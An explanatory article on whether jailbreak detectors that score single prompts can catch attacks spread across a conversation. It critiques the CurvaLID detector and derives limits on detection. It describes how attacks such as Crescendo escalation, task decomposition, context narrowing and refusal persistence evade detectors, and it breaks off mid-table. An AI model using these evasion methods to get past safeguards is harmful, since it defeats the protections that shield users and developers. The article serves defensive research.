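# Can Prompt-Level Detectors Catch Jailbreaks Spread Across a Conversation?

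## What do prompt-level detectors look at, and what does a conversation add?

A jailbreak is input that gets a language model, such as Gemini or Claude, to produce content that its safety training or its developer's policy forbids. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of Google DeepMind's own safeguards, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training techniques are not robust enough. Developers therefore add jailbreak detectors, which examine the model's input, internal activity or output and estimate whether someone is attacking the model.

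A prompt is one user message, a turn is a prompt with the model's reply, and a conversation is the ordered series of turns in one session. Many detectors are prompt-level, meaning they score each prompt on its own, while conversation-level detectors base their score on several turns together. The difference matters because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several prompts that each look ordinary.

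### Where a detector sits and what it returns

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts detectors by when they act. Before the model runs, a detector has only the user's text. While the model runs, a detector can use its internal signals. These may be activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), or gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its error on a given text. After the model answers, a detector can examine the reply. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on detectors for encrypted model traffic, uses the same division.

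Each position has a drawback. A check on the prompt can stop an attack before the model writes anything, but it has to predict the reply. A check on activations or gradients needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. The reply is the most direct evidence of harm, but it comes last. Wang and colleagues found that the same detection model consistently added more delay on replies than on prompts, because it had to wait for the answer to finish. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards at Anthropic that shorten that wait by checking the reply in batches while the model is still writing it.

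Most detectors return a score, and the system blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. The user then gets a refusal instead of the answer. Some systems use two thresholds. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a detector that needs little compute passes low-scoring inputs, flags high-scoring ones, and sends the rest to a large language model for a decision. This design missed fewer attacks than the large model alone and used the large model less than 10% of the time.

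### The main kinds

Perplexity filters measure how improbable a text is according to a language model. The score is the average of −log p(token | all earlier tokens) over the prompt, so fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest score of any prompt in a list of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter then caught nearly every attack from a program that appends an optimised string of nonsense to a request. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models, and a variant that scores short stretches of text separately flagged about 9%. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter did extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and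 poorly against one that produces readable text. Such a filter is therefore poorly suited to detecting a jailbreak written as a fluent conversation.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. The best-known early one is Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained further on examples its own testers had labelled. It receives a list of forbidden categories, the text, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score.

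A third family of detectors uses the model's internals. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and it adds little computation because the model produces those activations anyway. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that uses gradients instead. The detector pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure", computes the gradient for that pair, and compares its direction with a stored reference derived from two unsafe prompts. The comparison is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In tests that required a yes-or-no answer, the detector flagged any prompt whose average similarity exceeded 0.25.

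Geometric detectors start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or text as a point in space, and compute distances, angles or dimension from such points. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector and covers only single-input attacks.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose that a detector examines 100 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, with these invented results:

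| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80/100 or 80%. Some papers report the false negative rate, the share of attacks missed, which is 1 − TPR, or 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs flagged, here 50/1,000 or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80/130 or about 62%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.70.

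Detectors with similar precision can differ widely in recall. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, Xie and colleagues measured nearly equal precision for their gradient detector (0.753) and Llama Guard (0.744), but recall of 0.667 and 0.396, respectively. About three in four of each detector's flags were correct, but Llama Guard missed about 60% of the unsafe prompts, compared with a third for the gradient detector.

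Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are. If the invented detector, with the same TPR and FPR, screened 100 attacks among 100,000 benign prompts, it would raise 5,000 false alarms alongside 80 correct flags, and its precision would fall below 2%. A detector whose FPR looks respectable in a table can therefore be useless in a product, so developers start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

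Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, can look acceptable even when the detector fails completely. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), one baseline classifier flagged every conversation in a test set. It missed no attacks, but its false positive rate was 100%. Its accuracy was still 63%, because 63% of the conversations were harmful.

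All these figures depend on the chosen threshold, whereas ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign input, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank attacks as safer than ordinary use. A high ROC-AUC shows that a good threshold may exist for that data, but does not identify it, and a threshold that works for the benign prompts in a laboratory test may work poorly for real users.

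### What one prompt leaves out

Suppose a user asks how beekeepers get a hive through the winter, reads the answer, and then types "Now write an article about that." The request is harmless, but the message alone doesn't show that. If the user had first asked how to slip goods past customs, the same message would have been a request for a smuggling guide.

A prompt-level detector computes its score from those six words alone, so it gives the same score in both conversations and, at any threshold, flags both or neither. Better training data, a larger classifier or a cleverer geometric measure cannot change this, because the information that distinguishes the two conversations is not in the input. People constantly type such follow-ups for innocent reasons, so the only workable choice is to let them through.

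That argument establishes a limit only for prompts of this type. It does not show how much a detector loses on actual attacks, whose prompts may name a suspicious subject or use a telltale phrase. Gradual escalation moves from harmless questions to a harmful result in small steps, and the automated attack Crescendo is the standard example. Whether any of those steps reveals the attack has to be measured.

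In the beekeeping case, including the earlier prompts makes it clear that "that" means wintering a hive. But the user's prompts are not always enough. Suppose the user asks for three topics for a school newspaper, the model lists three, and the user answers, "Write about the middle one." The middle topic appears only in the model's reply, so a detector given only the user's prompts cannot identify the article's topic.

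A detector can read the current prompt, a window of recent user prompts, all the user prompts so far, or the prompts together with the replies. A window is a fixed number of recent prompts joined together and scored as one text. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) compare the three prompt-only inputs. They leave out the replies because they want to stop an attack before the model generates its first harmful token, and they accept that the detector will miss any evidence that appears only in a reply.

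Where a detector runs does not determine how much of the conversation it receives. GradSafe works inside the model, but its original form is prompt-level because Xie and colleagues give the model one prompt at a time. Cunningham and colleagues use a classifier that assesses the incoming prompt in isolation, then judges each piece of the reply in the context of the whole conversation.

A detector that accepts a conversation does not necessarily make good use of it. Llama Guard's input format accepts many turns, and Wang and colleagues class the version that checks replies as a detector of whole sessions. But Inan and colleagues built its training set by keeping only the first human prompt from existing conversations and generating a new reply to it, so the examples contain no later turns from which the model could learn how a request develops.

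That choice was typical of its time. Sheta and colleagues observe that researchers developed most jailbreak defences for single prompts, and tested Llama Guard and GradSafe on isolated prompts. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues at IBM Research, 2024) presented a library of compact classifiers that label text for harms from hate speech to jailbreaks, and listed "multi-turn detection" among its future directions. This mainly meant studying how conversations go wrong and how context alters the harm in a reply; better jailbreak detection was listed separately. Dedicated multi-turn detectors have followed, including SafeDream, THRD, G-Guard and TurnGate, all named in *SpecGuard* (2026), and the whole-conversation classifier in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and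 colleagues, 2026).

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* compares its detector, JDPI, with and without earlier user prompts as input, on the same recorded conversations. JDPI flagged a conversation if any turn scored above the threshold. With only the current prompt as input, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 51.2% of benign ones. With all user prompts so far, it missed 4.2% and flagged 22.0%.

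Adding the conversation history mostly reduced false alarms. The percentages match a test set of 142 harmful and 82 benign conversations, and if that was its size, the detector wrongly flagged 24 fewer benign conversations and caught three more attacks with the history. Even then, it would stop more than one in five benign conversations, far too many for a public chatbot. The conversations were also fixed recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the detector.

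## How does a geometric detector judge a single prompt?

Yung and colleagues at the University of Melbourne built CurvaLID, a geometric detector that combines two measurements. PromptLID is based on the position of a prompt's point relative to its nearest neighbours, and TextCurv on how sharply the text changes direction from one word to the next. In the March 2025 version of their paper, the researchers report that CurvaLID correctly classified 99.2% of prompts in its main test and missed no attacks.

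Unlike GradSafe, CurvaLID needs nothing from the protected model, so an operator can put the same detector in front of any chatbot. Training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* proposes HyPE, a detector that models benign prompts in hyperbolic space and treats harmful prompts as outliers. Hyperbolic space is curved, and volume grows much faster with distance there than in ordinary space.

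### Turning the prompt into points

CurvaLID first uses RoBERTa, an existing language model, to convert each token (roughly a word) of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding. It then pads short prompts so that every input has the same length.

The vectors go into a small convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a window along the text and computes a new vector at each position from the words inside the window. CurvaLID has two such layers, each with a window three positions wide. The first produces 32 numbers per position and the second 64. Another layer combines all positions into 128 numbers, which represent the whole prompt as a single point.

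The network's training task has nothing to do with harm. It receives only benign prompts and learns to tell which of four datasets each one came from:

- Orca, a collection of instructions for language models
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing chatbots
- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions

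CurvaLID uses the vectors the network computes while classifying a prompt, not the classification itself. To sort the four datasets well, the network has to arrange benign prompts in an orderly way, and Yung and colleagues expect attacks, which this network wasn't trained on, to fit that arrangement badly. PromptLID uses the single point for the whole prompt, while TextCurv uses the separate vectors from the two convolutional layers.

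### PromptLID

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet, it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid block by eight. These factors are 2¹, 2² and 2³, and the exponent is the dimension. Data described by 128 numbers may lie close to a thin sheet in 128-dimensional space, so the local dimension can be far below 128.

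The formal definition uses F(r), the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the chosen point, and F′(r), the rate at which that probability grows. LID is the limit of

r × F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = c × rᵈ, then F′(r) = c × d × rᵈ⁻¹, and the expression equals d, the dimension.

A detector has only a finite number of neighbours to work with, so it has to estimate this limit. The standard method-of-moments estimate is

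LID ≈ m / (w − m)

where m is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours and w is the distance to the k-th, the farthest of them. The formula follows from the same growth law. If the number of neighbours grows as rᵈ out to distance w, their mean distance is w × d / (d + 1), and solving for d gives m / (w − m). In a space of many dimensions, most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge, so m is close to w and the estimate is large.

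With k = 4, a prompt whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a mean distance of 2.5, so the estimate is 2.5 / (4 − 2.5), or about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 instead, the mean is 3.7 and the estimate is 3.7 / (4 − 3.7), or about 12.3. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but the first prompt also has much closer neighbours, as it would inside a cluster, while the second is almost equally far from all four, as it would be if it stood apart from a cluster.

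The score depends only on the ratios between the distances. Distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 1.7, so a prompt can be far from everything else and still have a low score.

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor k, which would turn 1.7 and 12.3 into 6.7 and 49.3. The pseudocode in the appendix omits that factor but averages only the first k − 1 distances, which gives 1.0 and 9.0. For a fixed k, all three versions rank prompts in the same order, so the same prompts look most unusual. But because the values differ, readers can't take a published PromptLID value as a literal number of dimensions.

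PromptLID averaged 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for attacks, and attack scores spanned a much wider range. Yung and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks pushing prompts into sparse, poorly defined regions that ordinary text seldom reaches.

The gap depends heavily on the choice of points. The researchers first treated each word as a point, with the rest of the prompt as its neighbourhood, and averaged the LID over all words. Most datasets averaged around 10, whether benign or not. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "to", which reveal little about a prompt's content. Removing them made the scores steadier, but the two groups still overlapped, with dataset averages of 3.9 to 6.1 for benign prompts and 4.1 to 7.3 for attacks.

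A single estimate of dimension for all the words of a prompt did no better. This estimate mostly tracked the prompt's length, with a correlation of 0.92.

### TextCurv

In geometry, curvature is the change in a curve's direction divided by the distance travelled along it. A road that turns 90 degrees within ten metres is more sharply curved than one that makes the same turn over a hundred. TextCurv applies this idea to text by treating each word's vector as a direction of travel. For consecutive vectors u and v, with lengths |u| and |v|,

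TextCurv = angle between u and v / (1/|u| + 1/|v|)

with the angle in radians. Suppose u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2). They are at right angles, so the angle is about 1.57. Each has length 2, so the denominator is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and TextCurv is 1.57. If v pointed halfway between those two directions and kept its length, the angle and the score would both halve, to 0.79.

The denominator stands in for distance travelled. Doubling the length of both vectors in the first example halves the denominator and doubles the score to 3.14, whereas enlarging an ordinary curve without changing its angles reduces its curvature. Yung and colleagues chose the inverse lengths because earlier research suggests that longer word vectors carry more meaning, and they wanted turns between more meaningful words to count for more. They prove that the angle between two vectors matches the change of direction in the geometric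 definition, but the denominator rests on a hypothesis about language. "Curvature" is therefore partly an analogy, and TextCurv has to be judged by whether it separates attacks from benign prompts.

On RoBERTa's original word vectors, it barely does. Benign prompts averaged 4.91 and attacks 5.42, a difference of about 10% (the paper puts it at 13%). The difference grew once the text had passed through the convolutional layers:

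| Layer | Benign average | Attack average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.626 | 0.881 | +41% |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.325 | 0.446 | +37% |

The researchers repeated this with four other language models in place of RoBERTa, and each time the attack average was at least 30% higher in both layers. Much of the difference therefore comes from the network trained to sort the four benign datasets, and the difference might change if that network were trained on other text.

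CurvaLID averages TextCurv over the whole prompt, so a short odd passage has little effect on a long prompt's mean. If 20 words in a 200-word prompt had the first-layer attack average of 0.881 and the other 180 had the benign average of 0.626, the prompt's mean would be 0.65, much closer to the benign average.

### The decision

The last component is another small neural network. Its only inputs are the PromptLID value and the two mean TextCurv values, one from each convolutional layer. It learns from labelled examples of benign prompts and attacks which combinations of the three numbers indicate an attack, and then classifies each new prompt as benign or an attack. Two prompts with the same three numbers therefore get the same classification, even if they are about different subjects.

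Most of the detector's accuracy comes from PromptLID. A classifier using only PromptLID reached an accuracy of 0.958, flagging 1.3% of benign prompts and missing 6.8% of attacks. A classifier using only TextCurv from a single layer reached 0.783, whichever layer was used. TextCurv is still useful, because the full detector caught the attacks that PromptLID alone missed. The reported result for TextCurv from both layers without PromptLID contains an error, since the overall accuracy (0.777) cannot be lower than the accuracy on both benign prompts (0.960) and attacks (0.884).

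### The main test

Yung and colleagues collected 1,200 benign prompts, 300 from each of the four datasets, and 1,319 adversarial prompts from four sources. Two of the adversarial sources, SAP and DAN, contain readable prompts that use social engineering, such as asking the model to play a role. GCG contains the nonsense-string attacks that perplexity filters catch easily, and MathAttack contains reworded math problems.

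CurvaLID correctly classified all the adversarial prompts and 98.4% of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 99.2%. Accuracy on the benign datasets ranged from 96.8% for Orca to 100% for MMLU.

These figures probably come from only some of the prompts. An accuracy of 0.968 is impossible with 300 prompts, since 290 correct answers give 0.967 and 291 give 0.970. The most likely explanation is that the researchers trained the classifier on most of the data and tested it on the rest. If they held back a fifth, each benign figure comes from about 60 prompts, and a single mistake would change it by almost two percentage points. The perfect result on attacks would come from about 264 prompts, so the true miss rate could still be around 1%.

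A false positive rate of 1.6% is also high for a public chatbot. It is about 30 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged.

In further tests on six collections covering more kinds of attack, CurvaLID caught 99.6% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 2.5% of benign prompts. One of the six, DrAttack, breaks a harmful request into fragments and has the model reassemble them. CurvaLID caught all of these attacks, but each one put all its fragments in a single prompt. If an attacker sent the fragments as separate prompts, each prompt would contain much less evidence of the attack.

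CurvaLID's most encouraging results are on fluent text. The researchers took attacks from DAN and from PAIR and Persuasive Attack, two collections of readable persuasion, and had GPT-4o reorder the words in each sentence while keeping the meaning. CurvaLID still caught between 96% and 100% of each collection, so it can detect more than nonsense strings, which is an advantage over a perplexity filter. TextCurv separated these attacks from benign prompts less clearly, with averages about 25% above the benign ones, but the average PromptLID remained high at 18.2.

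### Unfamiliar prompts or harmful ones?

CurvaLID could achieve these results by recognising harmful intent or by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The second explanation is plausible because the convolutional network learns to detect whatever distinguishes one dataset from another, including length, layout and subject, and the final classifier then learns from examples of the same attack collections that the researchers use to test it.

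Some of those collections are highly uniform. To make the GCG set, Yung and colleagues generated one universal suffix for 349 harmful requests, so a detector that learned to recognize that suffix would catch all of them. The SAP set has 40 prompts for each of eight harmful goals. A held-out prompt from either set closely resembles prompts in the classifier's training data.

The MathAttack results are the clearest sign that CurvaLID responds to something other than harm. The 300 MathAttack prompts, nearly a quarter of the adversarial total, are word problems altered so that models get the answer wrong. Typical words in them include "apples", "money", "sold" and "bought". They don't ask for forbidden content, so they are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, yet CurvaLID flagged every one. It may have picked up traces of the alteration. But the benign prompts included no matching set of unaltered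 problems, so it may equally have learned to treat word problems like these as adversarial, in which case it would also flag ordinary math homework.

The test on other languages has a similar flaw, because the harmful prompts were in nine languages, from Chinese to Swahili, while the benign prompts came from the same four English datasets. CurvaLID achieved 0.994 accuracy on the harmful prompts, which the researchers present as evidence that it works across languages. A program that flagged anything not written in English would have done just as well, and the test doesn't show how CurvaLID would treat a harmless question in Swahili.

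The researchers limited CurvaLID's training data in two experiments. In the first, they trained it with only Orca and MMLU as benign data and tested it on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. In the second, they replaced the final classifier with methods that learn what is normal without examples of attacks. Local outlier factor compares the density of data around a prompt with the density around its neighbours. Isolation forest measures how easily random divisions of the data separate a prompt from the rest.

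| Version of CurvaLID | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0% | 1.6% |
| Tested on benign datasets absent from training | 0% | 5.9% |
| No attack examples, local outlier factor | 16.0% | 4.7% |
| No attack examples, isolation forest | 9.8% | 9.0% |

On new benign datasets, the detector's overall accuracy fell from 0.992 to 0.982, which Yung and colleagues regard as a small drop. But the false alarm rate, which matters more to an operator, nearly quadrupled. On TruthfulQA alone, it rose from 1.4% to 8.1%. The new prompts were still short, tidy questions, much like the training data in style.

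Versions of CurvaLID that used no attack examples had an overall accuracy of about 0.9. They missed 10% or more of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 5% to 9% of benign prompts. These versions were tested on a wider mix of attacks than in the main test, so the results are not exactly comparable. These results are still a better guide to how CurvaLID would handle a new type of attack, because an operator would have no examples of it.

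Length could also explain part of the separation, because half of the benign prompts were shorter than about 106 characters. When the researchers removed those prompts, overall accuracy stayed almost the same, at 0.990, but false alarms on Orca rose to 7.8%. Length is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but the researchers did not rule it out, because they did not match the remaining benign prompts to the attacks in length.

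The benign data also leave out most of what people type into a chatbot. They come from question and instruction sets, which consist of complete, self-contained requests, so they lack the fragments, corrections, pasted emails, long role-play set-ups, and follow-ups such as "make it shorter" found in chat logs. The lack of role-play matters particularly because many DAN attacks rely on it, and a detector trained without benign examples of role-play may treat the format itself as a sign of attack. Measuring how often CurvaLID would flag such messages would require a test on real conversations.

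### What the scope leaves open

Yung and colleagues distinguish single-input attacks, which they call zero-shot, from attacks carried out through continuous dialogue, and state that their research "focuses on zero-shot text prompt attacks". CurvaLID's 99.2% accuracy is therefore no evidence for or against its ability to detect an attack spread over several prompts.

CurvaLID's design suggests that it would struggle with gradual escalation. It is designed to detect prompts that are unusual compared with ordinary ones or whose wording shifts abruptly. An early step in an escalation may be a short, well-formed question on a legitimate subject, much like the benign questions in the training data. Such a prompt would probably get a low PromptLID and an unremarkable TextCurv, and passing it would be the correct decision based on the classifier's three inputs.

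Joining all the prompts into one text would give CurvaLID the missing context, but it was trained on short, separate requests, and averaging over the whole conversation would dilute any telling passage. A different geometric approach would represent each turn as a point and measure the path from one turn to the next, capturing how the conversation changes rather than how any one prompt is worded.

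## How can an attack be spread over prompts that each look harmless?

A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak that uses two or more prompts in one conversation. The attacker can put part of a harmful request in an earlier turn, which the model will use but a prompt-level detector won't take into account.

Researchers usually sort these attacks by the attacker's method. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, separates attacks that apply psychological pressure, those that shift context or attention, and those that split a task into parts. It is more useful for a defender to sort them by what evidence is missing from the current prompt and where that evidence is, because this determines what input a detector needs.

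### Where the missing evidence is

In gradual escalation, the user keeps asking the model to build on what it has just written. Each request can go slightly further while its wording still looks harmless, so much of the evidence of the attack is in the model's replies.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, introduced Crescendo, an attack spread over prompts that each look harmless. The paper's title is an example of such a prompt. Researchers typically run Crescendo with three language models: one writes the user's prompts, one is the target, and one judges whether the target's latest reply meets the attacker's goal. If the target refuses, the model writing the prompts can abandon that step and try another.

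These attacks are short, so a detector will often have only three or four prompts to work with. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks of at most eight turns each against four openly available models. About 70% succeeded, in an average of 3.3 turns. Sheta and colleagues' 149 successful attacks averaged 3.1 user prompts. Another 51 of their runs crashed because the attacking model's input grew too long, so their average may leave out some longer attacks.

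An attacker can also refer back to the model's replies without escalating step by step. Hu and colleagues describe "context narrowing", in which an ordinary discussion ends with a request to rewrite the earlier material in a harmful form. Only the last prompt is unusual, and its meaning depends on text that the model wrote.

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A hotel clerk who won't reveal a guest's room number might still say which floor the guest is on, which side of the building the room faces and whether it is next to the lift. Each answer seems innocent, but together they identify the room. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents that handle private information, cites such attacks as one reason a detector that works on explicit jailbreaks can fail over several turns.

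When an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, the evidence missing from any one prompt is in the other prompts and their answers. The attacker never has to state the goal in the conversation and can combine the answers afterwards, in which case checking each reply separately could also fail. Sending the parts in separate conversations also defeats a detector that receives only one complete conversation.

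Other attacks use an early prompt to set up a fictional scene, give the model a role, or define a term that later prompts rely on. People often do this innocently. A novelist might tell the model that Finch is the narrator's brother and later ask, "What does Finch do next?", which makes sense only to someone who knows who Finch is. In an attack, the early prompt gives a harmful meaning to a later prompt that looks harmless by itself.

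Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, add that early turns can make the model more cooperative and lead it to accept assumptions before the harmful request becomes explicit. A detector could find this evidence in the user's prompts alone if it looks back far enough. A window of three prompts would miss a definition given ten prompts earlier.

After the model refuses a harmful request, the attacker can also keep rephrasing it from different angles until the model complies. Hu and colleagues call this "refusal persistence". The current prompt doesn't show that the model has already refused or that the user keeps returning to the subject. But each version still asks for something harmful, so a prompt-level detector is more likely to catch it than a bland follow-up, and it gets another chance with every attempt.

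Refusals alone don't identify an attacker, because models sometimes refuse legitimate requests and honest users rephrase those too.

Hu and colleagues built a training set of 48,339 jailbreak conversations, including 4,986 of gradual escalation, 4,657 of refusal persistence, 2,095 of task decomposition and 253 of context narrowing. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each method, but a detector trained on this set would have few examples of context narrowing to learn from.

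### A ceiling on prompt-level detection

If attack prompts resemble benign ones closely enough, no prompt-level detector can catch many attacks without also flagging many benign prompts. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two groups. This is the largest difference, over all possible sets of prompts, between the fraction of attack prompts that fall in the set and the fraction of benign prompts that do. It is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution and 1 when they have no prompts in common.

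Suppose that there are only three kinds of prompt, with these invented shares at a particular turn:

| Kind of prompt | Benign conversations | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New question | 60% | 58% |
| Follow-up question | 30% | 30% |
| Request to rewrite something | 10% | 12% |

The largest gap is for rewriting requests, 12% against 10%, so the distance is 0.02.

The prompts that a detector flags also form a set, and its TPR and FPR are the attack and benign shares in that set. The gap between them can't exceed the largest possible gap, so

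TPR ≤ FPR + total variation distance

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses the same inequality to examine the limits of software that identifies AI-written essays. The inequality holds for any detector, however large or well trained.

Under the any-turn rule, the system flags a conversation if any one of its turns scores above the threshold. The share of attacks with at least one flagged turn can't exceed the sum of the shares flagged at each turn. Over m turns, therefore,

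share of attacks caught ≤ (FPR₁ + TV₁) + (FPR₂ + TV₂) + … + (FPRₘ + TVₘ)

where TV₁ is the total variation distance at turn 1, and so on.

A prompt-level detector ignores earlier turns, so the share of attack prompts it flags at a given turn depends only on which prompts attackers send at that turn. How attackers combine prompts into conversations affects only whether the flags fall in the same conversation or in different ones. Adding the shares for all turns gives an upper limit on the share of attacks flagged, which the defender reaches only if no attack receives more than one flag.

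Suppose that the FPR is 0.1% at every turn, the rate Anthropic's researchers chose for several of their classifiers. The table shows the largest share of attacks that any prompt-level detector could catch:

| Distance at each turn | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| 0.20 | 60.3% | No limit |

In the last case, the sum for five turns exceeds 100%, so the inequality rules nothing out. The inequality is a serious constraint only when attackers' prompts are very close to ordinary ones.

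Even at small distances, the ceiling may be much higher than what a detector can reach, as two invented cases with a distance of 0.02 show. In the first, 2% of attack prompts contain a phrase that benign users never type, and the rest match ordinary prompts. A detector can flag the phrase and catch those 2% with no false alarms. In the second, 3% of attack prompts and 1% of benign prompts are about a certain subject, and the two groups are otherwise identical. To keep its FPR at 0.1%, the detector can flag only a tenth of the prompts on that subject, so it catches 0.3% of attack prompts at each turn. Over five turns it would catch at most 1.5% of attacks, far below the ceiling of 10.5%.

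*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) calculates an example from another field, privacy attacks that try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a total variation distance of at most 0.10, the inequality allows a true positive rate of up to 10.1%, but the best possible test reaches only about 0.2%.

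None of this limits a detector that takes several prompts together. Suppose every conversation has two prompts, and the first is X or Y, equally often. In benign conversations, X is always followed by P and Y by Q, while in attacks X is always followed by Q and Y by P. Each prompt is exactly as common in attacks as in benign use, so the distance is 0 at both turns. But a detector that receives both prompts can separate the two groups perfectly.

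The same mathematics applies to a conversation-level detector, but the distance is between whole conversations instead of single prompts. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a paper on groups of software agents that jointly probe a web service, gives the best possible accuracy as (1 + distance) / 2 when attacks and benign cases are equally common. At a distance of 0, the best possible accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The defender then has to find new context, reveal less, or accept some loss.

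The trade publication SC Media reported that Microsoft, where Crescendo's inventors work, had adopted a filter that looks at the pattern of a conversation. Microsoft announced updates to its AI products, including its Copilot assistants, to reduce the impact of Crescendo.

It is hard to know how close real attack prompts are to benign ones, because most prompts are unique and researchers can't count how often each occurs in the two groups. The distance between the groups is at least any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If a detector catches 40% of attack prompts and flags 1% of benign ones, for example, the distance is at least 0.39. A failed detector doesn't set a maximum, because a better detector might find a difference that it missed.

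The distance also depends on which benign users are in the comparison. A question about toxic chemicals may be rare among all chatbot prompts but common among those from chemistry students. Attackers' early questions could therefore differ from general traffic and still closely match the questions of honest specialists. A detector that flagged the subject would catch some attacks, but its false alarms would fall mainly on those specialists.

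### What this means for CurvaLID

Reducing a prompt to CurvaLID's three numbers can't create differences between attack prompts and benign ones, so CurvaLID can't exceed the ceiling. It may fall well short, because the reduction can discard some of the differences.

If an attacker's prompt lies among benign prompts, the distances to its nearest neighbours will usually be ordinary, and so will its PromptLID. The calculation does not use the previous prompt or the model's reply.

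TextCurv compares each word with the next within a single prompt. Five prompts of ten words each contain 45 pairs of consecutive words. Joining the prompts into one text would add only four pairs, one at each boundary, and CurvaLID would average them with the other 45. Each added pair would contain only the last word of one prompt and the first word of the next, which reveals little about how the two requests relate.

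These conclusions are inferences from CurvaLID's design, because nobody appears to have published a test of it on multi-turn attacks. Yung and colleagues list spam detection, human feedback and noisy prompts as directions for future work, but not multi-turn conversations.

### Clues that real attacks leave

An attack whose prompts perfectly matched benign ones would be an extreme case, and many real attackers write prompts that are far from a perfect match. Sheta and colleagues used a collection of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, sorted by tactic. The tactics include disguised wording, injected instructions, demands for a particular output format and direct requests. Any of these can leave a clue in a single prompt.

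Under the any-turn rule, an attack counts as caught if the detector flags any one of its prompts. The first four prompts may be indistinguishable from ordinary use, but if the fifth names what the attacker wants, a detector that runs before the model answers can still stop the harmful reply. Spreading an attack over several prompts therefore protects the attacker only if the last prompt also looks harmless.

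Crescendo spreads an attack over prompts that often look harmless. The gradient-based detector that Sheta and colleagues tested gave successful Crescendo attacks scores similar to or lower than those of benign conversations, even though the attacking model wasn't trying to fool it. The human-written attacks stood out more. The researchers attribute the low scores to Crescendo's method of building up context while keeping the user's prompts close to ordinary ones. The target model's training may also contribute, because a model that refuses explicit requests gives the attacker a reason to use milder wording, which is harder for a detector to recognise.

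### How much do the extra turns add?

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They used 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models:

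| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
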